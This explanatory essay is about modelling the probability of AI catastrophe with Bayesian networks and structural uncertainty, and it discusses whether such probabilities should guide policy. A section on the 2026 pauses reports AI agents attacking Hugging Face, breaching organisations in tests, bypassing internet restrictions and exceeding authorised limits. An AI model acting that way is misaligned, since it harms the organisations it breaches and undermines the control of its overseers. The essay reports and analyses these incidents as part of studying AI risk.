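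In the example, once humanity has survived the first period, the risk over the other two is 6.5% if there was a warning and 15.5% if there wasn't, so, oddly, an alarming accident should make people less worried. FRI's superforecasters reasonably expected such events to make them more worried. An accident can prompt people to act, but it is also evidence that AI is more dangerous than they thought.

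The network can include both effects if it has a node for how dangerous AI is, with arrows to warnings and catastrophes in every period. Suppose AI is equally likely to be of a dangerous kind or a safer kind. The dangerous kind has a 16% risk of catastrophe under loose rules, a 3.2% risk under tight rules and a 50% chance of warnings. For the safer kind, these figures are 4%, 0.8% and 10%. The averages match the original numbers. The remaining risk after the first period is now 8.6% with a warning and 12% without one. A warning still means lower remaining risk, but the difference is much smaller than before, and with a weaker government response a warning would mean higher risk.

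The basic example needs only five probabilities, even for thirty periods, as long as those probabilities stay the same from one period to the next. That assumption is hard to believe when AI is changing quickly, but giving each of ten periods its own probabilities would take about fifty numbers. Modellers can instead revise a static graph often, though participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that the field has too few resources to keep up.

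Modellers also have to decide what information the network carries from one period to the next. In the example, a government that ignores one warning is still 80% likely to respond to the next. Suppose instead that half of governments always respond to warnings and half respond 60% of the time. The chance of a response to the first warning is still 80%, but a government that ignores it must be of the second kind, so its chance of responding to another is only 60%. A node for the kind of government, with arrows to every period, would include this difference in the model.

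### Pilditch's yearly runs

A model can give results for many years without being dynamic in this sense. Pilditch's network, in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, estimated risk for each year, but it calculated each year separately with its own inputs, so nothing in the 2050 run could affect the 2051 run. Pilditch acknowledges this and sets such effects "to one side" in the first version.

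This affects Pilditch's estimate of the risk by 2070 given that somebody has built AGI. The network represents whether AGI exists but not when somebody built it, so the estimate is the same for a system that has been running for 25 years and one that is a week old. He notes this sequencing problem in a footnote.

Warning shots also have no node of their own, although Pilditch mentions them when explaining several of his numbers. Earlier partial failures might teach people to recognise misuse, lead countries to separate their computer systems, or reduce the incentive to deploy an AGI. He includes each effect in a different probability. A reader who thinks warning shots are unlikely would have to adjust all those probabilities by hand, without knowing how much each depends on warning shots.

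Pilditch suggests moving to a dynamic Bayesian network or splitting the model into parallel worlds. In the second approach, once an event becomes likely enough, one copy of the model continues as if it has happened and another as if it hasn't. This is easy with one event, but ten yes-or-no events could produce 1,024 worlds, so a modeller would have to choose the few events that matter most.

### Decisions, races and simulations

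Someone advising a government may not want to predict its policy. They can instead make policy a decision node and compare the options. In the three-period example, the total risk is 27.1% if the government keeps the rules loose and 5.9% if it tightens them at the start. This is the right comparison for the government, but everyone else still needs the probability that the government will choose each option, which a decision node doesn't contain.

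Decision nodes also become awkward when several people decide at once. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, where each team can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. How careful each team should be depends on how careful the others are, so their choices form a loop. The paper resolves this loop by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone.

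A much simpler race with invented numbers illustrates this. Two teams can each be careful or hasty. The winner's AI causes a disaster 5% of the time if the team was careful and 30% if it was hasty. Teams that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a hasty team beats a careful one 80% of the time. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0.

If each team also values the other's safe victory at 0, being hasty against a careful rival is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, while being careful is worth 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. Being hasty is also better against a hasty rival, so both teams are hasty and the risk of disaster is 30%. If each team values the other's safe victory at 0.9, being careful is better whatever the other team does, and the risk is 5%. If they value it at 0.5, each team does best by copying the other. It is then stable for both to be careful or for both to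 be hasty, and the game alone doesn't determine which will happen.

In the original model, too, enmity between teams can increase the danger, as can a larger number of teams, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, *Racing to the Precipice* finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. If a network's builders assumed that sharing information always reduces the danger, one of its arrows would have the wrong effect.

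A game and a Bayesian network can be used together. A modeller who is unsure how hostile the teams are could make hostility a node, solve the game for each level of hostility and enter the results in the probability table for disaster. The table would then account for the feedback loop, so the graph would not need to include it.

Agent-based simulation, which Jackson and colleagues mention as another alternative, can handle more complicated reactions. The modeller programs rules for many companies, governments or attackers and lets these agents interact over time. The simulation can include any feedback loop, but each rule is an assumption about behaviour, and it can be hard to tell which rules produced the result.

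### Sleepwalk bias and late responses

All the remedies that involve predicting people's reactions need an estimate of how people respond to danger. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that forecasters tend to underestimate this response. He calls this "sleepwalk bias" because forecasters treat people as if they would sleepwalk into a disaster they can see coming. His examples include the Y2K computer problem, predictions that the world would run short of resources, and Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution.

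Schubert suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it. The second is that people confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. In the three-period example, 27.1% is a warning and 21.5% is a prediction, so reporting 27.1% as a forecast would confuse the two.

Readers replied with cases where people failed to act in time, such as the outbreak of the First World War, the sinking of the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert answered that he had never claimed people always respond, only that forecasters expect them to fail more often than they do. Nobody in the discussion had a representative sample of predictions to test that claim. Successes are also hard to count, because when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, people may have prevented it or it may never have been coming.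 One reader suspected that many famous scares were of the second kind.

The opposite error is to assume that a response will come in time when it will come too late. The table shows how much the three-period result depends on these assumptions.

| Assumption about the rules | Total risk |
|---|---|
| They never tighten | 27.1% |
| They may tighten, but take effect one period late | 25.1% |
| They may tighten, as in the original example | 21.5% |
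| They are certain to tighten after the first period | 13.6% |
| They are tight from the start | 5.9% |

Delaying the response by one period removes nearly two thirds of its benefit. If the original example is right, someone confident that governments will act after the first period will therefore underestimate the risk by more than a sleepwalk-biased forecaster overestimates it.

Schubert lists five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The danger may arrive too fast, be hard to observe, or seem less pressing to voters than other problems. Conflicts and free-riding may prevent cooperation, and the technical problem may be harder than people expected. AI risk models already have nodes for several of these conditions, including takeoff speed, deception and races between developers. A network can therefore give the response a different probability in each situation, as the toy network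 does for governance with and without a fast takeoff. Schubert suspects that forecasters don't distinguish enough between such situations.

Forecasts can cause a response. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that some predictions can't be accurate once people know about them. Suppose governments act only if the published risk is at least 15%, and that the true risk is 5% if they act and 30% if they don't. Any forecast of 15% or more then makes the true risk 5%, and any lower forecast makes it 30%, so no published forecast can be correct. If governments responded gradually, there could be a correct one. For instance, if the true risk were 30% minus half the published figure, a forecast of 20% would be accurate.

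The post recommends conditional predictions, which avoid the problem. The statement "30% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act" stays true whatever people do after reading it. A Bayesian network already contains such conditional probabilities, so its builders can publish them alongside the overall probability.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI companies responded to a warning by pausing some training. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose own models had breached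 three organisations during tests, paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause on training its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), traced the pause to an incident on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

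These pauses are evidence against the assumption that developers never respond, but they don't show how likely a response is. Suppose someone considered every response probability from 0 to 100% equally plausible before the summer. After one warning that led to a response, their average estimate would be 67%, with a 90% range from 22% to 97%. Replacing the 80% in the three-period example with 22% gives a total risk of 24.5%, and replacing it with 97% gives 20.7%.

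Counting the pauses as three separate responses would raise the average to 80% and narrow the range to 47–99%. But the pauses came within a few months of each other, and two were at the same company, so they are far from independent. News reports also differ on which incident led to the September pause, so it is unclear how many warnings to count.

The pauses also differ from the example's tight rules, which are permanent, because the first pause ended within weeks. If tight rules had a 50% chance of loosening again after each period, the example's total risk would rise from 21.5% to 22.6%, and the effect would grow over more periods. A modeller would therefore need the probability that a response lasts as well as the probability that it happens.

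Most of Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking were also absent. People noticed the incidents and had time to react, and their companies could halt their own training without anyone else's agreement. A model of AI catastrophe needs response probabilities mainly for cases where the danger is hidden or moves quickly, or where rivals would have to stop together. The 2026 pauses are weak evidence about how people would respond in those cases.

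## Uncertainty about which graph is right

A modeller can refine every number in a network and still get a bad answer if the graph is wrong. Most work on uncertainty in AI risk models is about the numbers. Froolow's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, for example, varied people's answers to a fixed set of questions and left structural uncertainty for another essay. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about what such an analysis holds fixed, and the table separates it from uncertainty about the numbers.

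| What is in doubt | Example |
|---|---|
| A number | Whether alignment succeeds 40% or 60% of the time in a fast takeoff |
| A node | Whether the model needs a node for warning shots |
| An arrow | Whether takeoff speed affects catastrophe directly, or only through alignment and governance |
| The direction of an arrow | Whether fast takeoffs weaken governance, or weak governance lets takeoffs become fast |
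| A definition | Whether "advanced AI" means AGI, transformative AI or an APS system |

Uncertainty about definitions can make the order of events uncertain too. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI with a certain effect on the world, such as very rapid economic growth. AGI is AI that performs well on a wide range of human tasks, while an APS system needs only the abilities that matter for gaining power. According to the workshop notes on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably come before TAI and perhaps before AGI. The researcher Matthew Barnett expects AGI first, with APS systems arriving between AGI and TAI or together with TAI. Most published forecasts are about AGI, and copying one into a node for APS systems is a mistake that better forecasting of AGI won't fix. For example, on some definitions, an AI that matches people at every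 task taking less than a minute is an AGI, but it might be unable to plan a takeover.

Modellers also disagree about whether catastrophe requires several things to go wrong or survival requires several things to go right. With six independent conditions at 50% each, the first structure gives a 1.6% chance of catastrophe and the second gives 98.4%. A person with consistent beliefs would get the same answer from either structure, but people who start by asking what catastrophe requires tend to list different conditions from people who start by asking what survival requires. A list of requirements for survival may rule out the possibility that humanity muddles through without a plan, as it has with earlier threats, while a list of requirements for catastrophe may omit other routes to it. The Analytica team concluded that people should also be uncertain about which structure to use.

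The relationships between the conditions also matter. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) criticises "linear" models of AI risk, in particular one with several layers of protection. Grossi argues that because of how the layers are structurally related, someone with no reason to favour any outcome should put the probability of doom higher than it first seems. Layers that share a cause of failure, like the safeguards in the toy network, are more likely to fail together than independent layers.

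### A direct arrow from takeoff to catastrophe

In the toy network, takeoff speed (F) affects catastrophe (C) only through alignment (A) and governance (G). Someone might object that a fast takeoff is dangerous even when both safeguards work, perhaps because armies and economies would change faster than anyone could adapt. Adding an arrow from F to C represents this direct effect. The table gives the new probabilities of catastrophe in a fast takeoff. The probabilities for other takeoff speeds stay the same.

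| What succeeds | Original graph, any takeoff | Graph with the direct arrow, fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and governance | 1% | 5% |
| Alignment only | 5% | 15% |
| Governance only | 20% | 50% |
| Neither | 60% | 90% |

The calculation works as before:

P(C | F) = 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.32 × 0.15 + 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.544

P(C) = 0.3 × 0.544 + 0.7 × 0.126 = 0.252

Adding the direct arrow therefore raises the estimated chance of catastrophe from 18.7% to 25.2%. A policy that guaranteed effective governance whatever the speed of takeoff would cut the risk by 10.3 percentage points in the original graph, to 8.4%, and by 10.9 points with the direct arrow, to 14.3%. The arrow changes the estimated risk much more than it changes the policy's benefit, so a funder who only wants to know how much the policy helps could leave the argument about the arrow unresolved.

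This isn't always true. Suppose governance makes no difference in a fast takeoff because the takeoff is over before a government can act, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is 10% with alignment and 84% without it. The overall risk is again 25.2%, but guaranteeing governance cuts it by only 4.1 points.

Both sets of numbers fit the graph with the direct arrow, and neither fits the original. Leaving out an arrow restricts the numbers, in this case by forcing the rows for fast and slow takeoffs to be equal. A modeller could therefore draw every possible arrow and express doubt about the arrows as doubt about the numbers, though this would take 15 inputs instead of 9. Adding arrows doesn't help with missing nodes, unclear definitions or arrows that may point the wrong way.

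### Observing governance and bringing it about

The 8.4% is the risk if somebody makes governance effective. Someone who merely learns that governance has been effective should arrive at a lower figure, 7.4%. Governance succeeds more often when takeoff is slow, so the news lowers the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 12.5%. Passing a law that guarantees effective governance gives no such reassurance, because in this graph governance has no influence on takeoff. With effective governance, the chance of catastrophe is 12.4% in a fast takeoff and 6.7% otherwise, which gives:

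P(C | G) = 0.125 × 0.124 + 0.875 × 0.067 = 0.074

P(C | do(G)) = 0.3 × 0.124 + 0.7 × 0.067 = 0.084

The "do" is Pearl's notation for setting a variable from outside. It removes the arrows leading into that variable and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. With the direct arrow from F to C, the gap is wider: 9.9% against 14.3%.

This calculation requires arrows that represent causes, not just inferences. Suppose a modeller draws the arrow from G to F instead, because effective governance is evidence that takeoff is slow. With suitable probability tables, the reversed graph gives the same probability for every combination of events. But no arrow leads into G, so anyone who treats the arrows as causes will remove no arrows, calculate 7.4% and overestimate the policy's benefit by a percentage point. This mistake is a risk with models like MTAIR's, whose arrows need not represent causes.

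The error can be much larger. In *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, Kaptein (2025) imagines a government agency whose records show that people who take job training do better at finding work. Expanding the programme will help if training causes employment but achieve nothing if people with good prospects are the ones who seek training, and the records look the same either way.

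### Graphs that data cannot tell apart

More data would not necessarily settle which graph is right. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the simplest case. The graphs X → Z → Y, X ← Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y all have the same single implication that an independence test could check, which is that X and Y are unrelated once Z is known. Data can identify a common effect, X → Z ← Y, because there X and Y are unrelated at first and become related once Z is known.

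As *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) explains, Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same connections, ignoring direction, and the same "v-structures". A v-structure is a common effect whose two causes have no arrow between them.

The toy network has four connections and one v-structure, A → C ← G. Reversing the arrow between F (takeoff speed) and G (governance) preserves all of these, so data on the four variables could not distinguish the two versions, even if the data came from a million planets like ours. But the two versions give different estimates of the risk that remains if governance is guaranteed. The risk is 8.4% if takeoff speed affects governance, and 7.4% if governance affects takeoff speed, because the policy then also makes a slow takeoff more likely.

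If the direct arrow from F to C is real, catastrophes would be more common after fast takeoffs even among planets where the same safeguards had worked. But humanity can observe only one planet, and no AI catastrophe has happened on it.

Experiments can distinguish between some graphs that observation can't, and *Causal Structure Learning* (2022) describes how interventions change which graphs are equivalent. If randomly chosen countries adopted strict rules and AI progress then slowed there, that would be evidence for an arrow from governance to takeoff speed, though only indirect evidence about a takeoff that crossed borders.

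### When experts draw different graphs

Two graphs can also differ without conflicting. Suppose an economist who has never thought about alignment or governance separately draws only F → C, with a 32.9% chance of catastrophe after a fast takeoff and 12.6% otherwise. The original toy network has no such arrow, but it gives the same probabilities for the two kinds of takeoff. The economist's arrow stands for the two paths the economist left out. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) defines when such graphs are compatible.

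*Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) gives rules for merging compatible causal models. Roughly, two experts' models are compatible if, for each variable they share, one model can be treated as the authority on what that variable depends on. When the models conflict only in some parts, the method isolates those parts and merges the rest. An alignment researcher's detailed model of A and a policy expert's detailed model of G could then fit into one network even if the two experts disagreed about F.

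Alrajeh and colleagues report a proof by Bradley, Dietrich and List that no rule for combining causal models meets a certain set of reasonable-looking requirements. They think their own method meets all but one of these requirements when the models are compatible, and that the remaining one is unreasonable. When the models are incompatible, Alrajeh and colleagues assign probabilities to the different ways of combining them, based on how reliable each expert seems.

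### Averaging over graphs

Bayesian model averaging treats the graph itself as one more unknown. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020) describes it as a variable whose states are the possible structures. The forecast is then a weighted average:

P(C) = P(C | graph 1) × P(graph 1) + P(C | graph 2) × P(graph 2) + …

If the original toy network and the version with the direct arrow each have a 50% chance of being right, averaging their results gives a 21.9% risk of catastrophe. The same method can give the probability of a single arrow. Because many graphs may remain plausible with modest data, *Being Bayesian about Network Structure* (Friedman, 2013) adds up the probabilities of all the graphs that contain the arrow.

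New evidence changes the weights through Bayes' theorem. Suppose takeoff is fast, both safeguards fail and humanity survives anyway. Survival in that case had a 40% chance under the original graph and a 10% chance under the direct-arrow version, so equal weights would become 80% for the original and 20% for the direct-arrow version.

Averaging guards against picking the most likely graph and ignoring the others. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) quotes an older warning that people who do this become too sure of their conclusions and take bigger risks than they realise. Kaptein's job training case shows when averaging matters. Suppose there is a 60% chance that training causes employment, and that expanding training brings benefits worth $100 million if it does and nothing if it doesn't. If expansion costs $70 million, an agency that treats the more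 likely graph as certain will expand and expect a gain of $30 million, while one that averages will expect a loss of $10 million and decline. If expansion costs $30 million, both will expand. Kaptein finds that averaging helps when the doubt about structure is substantial, the graphs imply very different effects and the losses are sensitive to the difference.

The obvious objection is that the weights are arbitrary. The two lists of six conditions give 1.6% and 98.4%, so moving the weight on the pessimistic list from 10% to 20% raises the forecast by almost ten percentage points, and there are no data for choosing between those weights. The 2023 Analytica model leaves its weights to the user for similar reasons. Even with data, the weights can be very sensitive to assumptions. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) points out that widening an already vague assumption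 about one parameter can divide a model's weight by 10 or 100.

The other main objection is that the list of graphs is incomplete. Four nodes allow 543 graphs without loops, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, before anyone adds a new node. The weights always add up to 100%, so they don't show whether the right graph is missing. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) therefore interprets a model's weight as the probability that it is the most useful one in the set, which is a much weaker claim than that it is true. When there is plenty of data but no correct model in the set, the weights tend to become overconfident. According to *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023), they concentrate too readily on one model, and a new sample from the same source can make them concentrate on a different one. But there are so few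 data on AI catastrophe that the weights will stay close to where people first set them.

Including near-copies of the same model can also skew the average. *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that these weights don't account for correlations between the forecasts being averaged. A modeller who weights three variants of Carlsmith's argument and one rival model equally puts 75% of the total weight on Carlsmith's approach, perhaps only because more people chose to adapt it.

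### The chance that the argument is flawed

A simpler method needs only one worked-out model and a guess about what lies outside it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a risk estimate is the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A, in this formula only, mean that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

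Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand, the overall chance is just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues think someone who gives this reasoning only a 10% chance of being right should still raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

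The one in a thousand figure comes from retractions. A statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a one in ten or one in a hundred chance of error in the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. It draws on a finding that about a tenth of papers in two leading journals had flawed statistics. Most of those flaws were rounding and copying mistakes, so one in ten is probably too high for an error that would overturn a conclusion.

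The formula matters most for the lowest estimates of AI risk. Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's six questions multiply to about two in ten million. If there is a 1% chance that those questions leave out an important route to catastrophe, and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, the total is about one in ten thousand, more than 400 times Thorstad's figure.

For moderate estimates, Ord and colleagues expect the correction to be tiny, perhaps the difference between 10% and 10.001%. But that assumes an argument with a small chance of being wrong. They suggest judging this chance by splitting it into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate (T), whether the model is adequate given the theory (M), and whether the calculations are correct (C, which here doesn't mean catastrophe):

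P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Someone might be 90% confident in the toy network's theory of how companies and governments behave, 80% in its graph and 97% in its arithmetic. The last figure isn't pessimistic, since Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets, and AMTAIR's printed tables contain swapped figures. Multiplying the three gives about a 70% chance that the argument is sound. If the risk is 1% when the argument is unsound, the total falls from 18.7% to 13.4%, and if it is 50%, the total rises to 28.1%. Allowing for flaws can therefore raise or lower a moderate estimate, but it would more likely lower one as high as Soares's 77%.

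The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), the probability of X if the argument fails, because the failed argument can't be used to estimate it. The formula averages over two models, and nobody can draw a graph of the second, which covers every alternative to the argument. The formula does at least include those alternatives in the calculation instead of giving them a weight of zero.

A second argument can shrink the gap if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. One safety analysis of the collider argued that any black holes it made would quickly decay, and that stable ones would probably be unable to lose their charge. If both claims were wrong, it argued, the survival of dense stars would still limit the danger. If two arguments each have a 30% chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, there is a 9% chance that both are flawed. AI risk models are poorly suited to this approach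 because Pilditch's network, the Analytica model and AMTAIR's main example all draw on Carlsmith's report and could repeat the same mistake.

Physicists made a mistake of this sort in an earlier safety case, when they argued that an accelerator was safe because collisions in nature haven't destroyed the Earth. Five years after the accelerator started up, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The corrected argument still gave a very low risk. The same bias affects the 80% weight on the original toy graph after humanity survives a fast takeoff, since no one would be left to record the result if humanity hadn't survived.

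### Ranges and robust choices

A modeller who doesn't trust any set of weights can report a range, such as 18.7% to 25.2% for the toy network with and without the direct arrow. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska, 2021) calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds on how well a decision rule performs when a causal network's numbers or influences change within stated limits. These bounds cover only the changes the modeller thought to allow, so the incomplete list of candidate graphs remains a problem.

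A range is also of little use to someone who has to act. They can instead look for a choice that does reasonably well under every graph, which is a common aim in research on decision-making under deep uncertainty. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) applies that research to the risk of people relying on AI tools for hard decisions. The table compares two idealised policies, one that guarantees effective governance and one that guarantees a slow takeoff, in four versions of the toy network.

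| Version | Risk with no policy | Risk with governance guaranteed | Risk with slow takeoff guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 18.7% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Direct arrow from F to C | 25.2% | 14.3% | 12.6% |
| Direct arrow, governance useless in a fast takeoff | 25.2% | 21.0% | 12.6% |
| Governance affects takeoff speed | 18.7% | 7.4% | 14.4% |

Both policies beat doing nothing in every version, so they are better than doing nothing however the versions are weighted. Choosing between them is harder. With equal weights, guaranteeing governance has a slightly lower average risk than a slow takeoff, 12.8% against 13.1%. But its worst result is 21.0%, compared with 14.4% for a slow takeoff, so a cautious government would choose the slow takeoff.

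Another rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best one available in a given version of the graph. The largest regret is 8.4 points for governance and 7.0 for a slow takeoff, so this rule again favours the slow takeoff, but only slightly.

Both cautious rules avoid weights by basing the choice on the most extreme version, however unlikely it is. Without the version in which governance is useless in a fast takeoff, guaranteeing governance would win under both rules, with a worst result of 14.3% and a largest regret of 1.7 percentage points. Someone who gave that version a 10% chance and the others 30% each would also prefer governance, because the average risk would be 11.1% rather than 13.2%. A government that assigns no probability to that version still has to decide whether to include it.

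## Whether numbers add insight or false precision

Someone who refuses to put a number on AI risk still has to decide what to do about it, and the decision implies something about the number. Suppose a measure would cost a government $50 billion and cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and the government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. The measure breaks even when the chance of catastrophe, p, satisfies

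0.1 × p × $100 trillion = $50 billion

which gives p = 0.5%. A government that accepts the other figures but rejects the measure is acting as if the chance were lower than that.

A researcher on the MTAIR project recommends starting from such thresholds. In a comment on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, the researcher wrote that an overall probability of doom matters only for specific decisions. This makes some disagreements irrelevant. People who put the chance at 5% and 50% should both support the measure above, but people who put it at 0.3% and 3% have a reason to keep arguing.

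Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue for numbers by comparing AI with industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They think risk models need both scenarios and estimates, because nobody can weigh risks against costs using scenarios alone, and estimates made without scenarios leave dangers out. Most published figures on AI risk are capability scores, which measure a source of danger but not the likelihood or size of the harm. In one option they describe, regulators compare a developer's risk estimates with limits set in advance. They add that all five industries they surveyed also use firm guarantees, which AI developers struggle to give because nobody fully understands how their systems work internally.

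*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* argues that people who dismiss each other as "doomers" or "accelerationists" can use a shared model to argue about one assumption at a time. The article concedes that AI experts may give 15% and 80% for the same question, a gap that would be unusual between two meteorologists forecasting rain, and that an expected-value calculation based on an average of such answers would be hard to defend. The case for the model therefore depends largely on whether it improves debate, and the article's main evidence that it does concerns oil platforms rather than AI.

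### Rigs-to-Reefs

The owners of 27 oil and gas platforms off southern California are required by their leases to remove the platforms completely, and doing so could cost more than $1 billion. Henrion, Bernstein and Swamy (2015), in *A Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms*, describe the Analytica model they built to compare the alternatives. The project team first narrowed a long list of proposals, including wind farms and hotels, to two main options. The owners could remove everything, or cut each structure off 85 feet below the surface and leave the rest as an artificial reef.

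The model scored both options on eight objectives, such as cost, fish production and strict compliance with the leases, and users set the weight of each. For the largest platform, compliance was the only objective whose weight could reverse the preference for a reef. Uncertainty about the cost of removal mattered less than disagreement about seven of the eight weights.

Partial removal would save about $500 million and do less environmental damage on most measures. Most parties came to support it, especially once the plan gave a share of the savings to ocean conservation. Only local environmental groups actively opposed it, because they feared that excusing oil companies from a full clean-up would encourage more drilling. In September 2010, California passed a law allowing the reefs.

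Henrion and colleagues call this a "near consensus", and the count of 20 out of 22 organisations comes from the AI modellers' article. Both accounts involve people from Lumina, which sells the software. Henrion wrote *Rigs to reefs a win-win for stakeholders* (2015) as Lumina's chief executive. Lumina's *From controversy to consensus* lists the oil company Chevron among the project's supporters.

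The agreement did not settle what would happen to the platforms. In December 2023 a federal agency recommended completely removing the 23 in federal waters, according to Montecito Journal's *Oil Platforms’ Removal*, an opinion piece that opposes the decision. The Log's *Decommissioning California’s oil platforms* reported that the state had neither a reef programme nor a plan for managing reefs. The engineer Byrd (2025), in *Idle Iron Decommissioning Offshore California and the Need to Amend Reefing Legislation*, calls the law "unworkable". A summary from California State University finds no option that all the parties clearly prefer. The example is good evidence that a model can help people agree on a plan and pass a law, but weaker evidence that it can resolve a dispute permanently.

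The conditions that helped in California are also mostly missing for AI. The team could estimate errors in its cost figures from earlier removals in the Gulf of Mexico, where estimates had a bias of 12% and a standard deviation of 23%. Carlsmith's reviewers gave total probabilities from 0.00002% to over 77%, and there are no past catastrophes to check them against. The Californian parties disagreed mainly about values, which a user can reflect by changing a weight, but people who argue about AI disagree about what will happen. The reef plan also saved money that the parties could share, whereas slowing AI development would impose large costs on some of them.

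A narrower AI dispute might come closer, such as a choice between two testing regimes when both sides accept the same incident data.

### The case against using the probabilities in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to such forecasts as research or for private decisions. But they say a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people can't reject. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability, and whether a forecaster's record could substitute for a justification.

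The usual way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, known as a reference class. Insurers do this with car accidents, and choosing a different group of past drivers might change their estimate by 20%. For AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

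Researchers can use a tested theory to estimate a risk that has no past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory covers technological progress and governance.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The top quarter of AI experts gave at least 12%, while the bottom quarter of superforecasters gave close to zero. The two medians fall on opposite sides of the 0.5% threshold in the example above, so a government would have to choose which group to believe.

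A good track record might help in choosing which forecasts to trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor think track records can't show who overestimates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and a trillion with another.

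Those figures are so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and few of the questions are about events with probabilities below 1%. A test limited to unlikely events would be much faster. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%. The test can therefore detect such overestimates, but the first objection still applies, because accuracy about 300 unlikely political or business events may not carry over to AI.

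Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for putting 0% on something that happens, which encourages forecasters to give higher estimates. Policymakers may not interpret the numbers as forecasters do. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

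### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, written while she worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, Hickman (2024) replies that words are worse than numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers will disagree about what "negligible" means. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. A reader of their essay argued similarly that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions raise it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high.

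Narayanan and Kapoor answer the charge of one-sidedness by saying that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable principle for deciding who has to make the argument, but it neither makes the danger smaller nor provides evidence for their own claim about restrictions.

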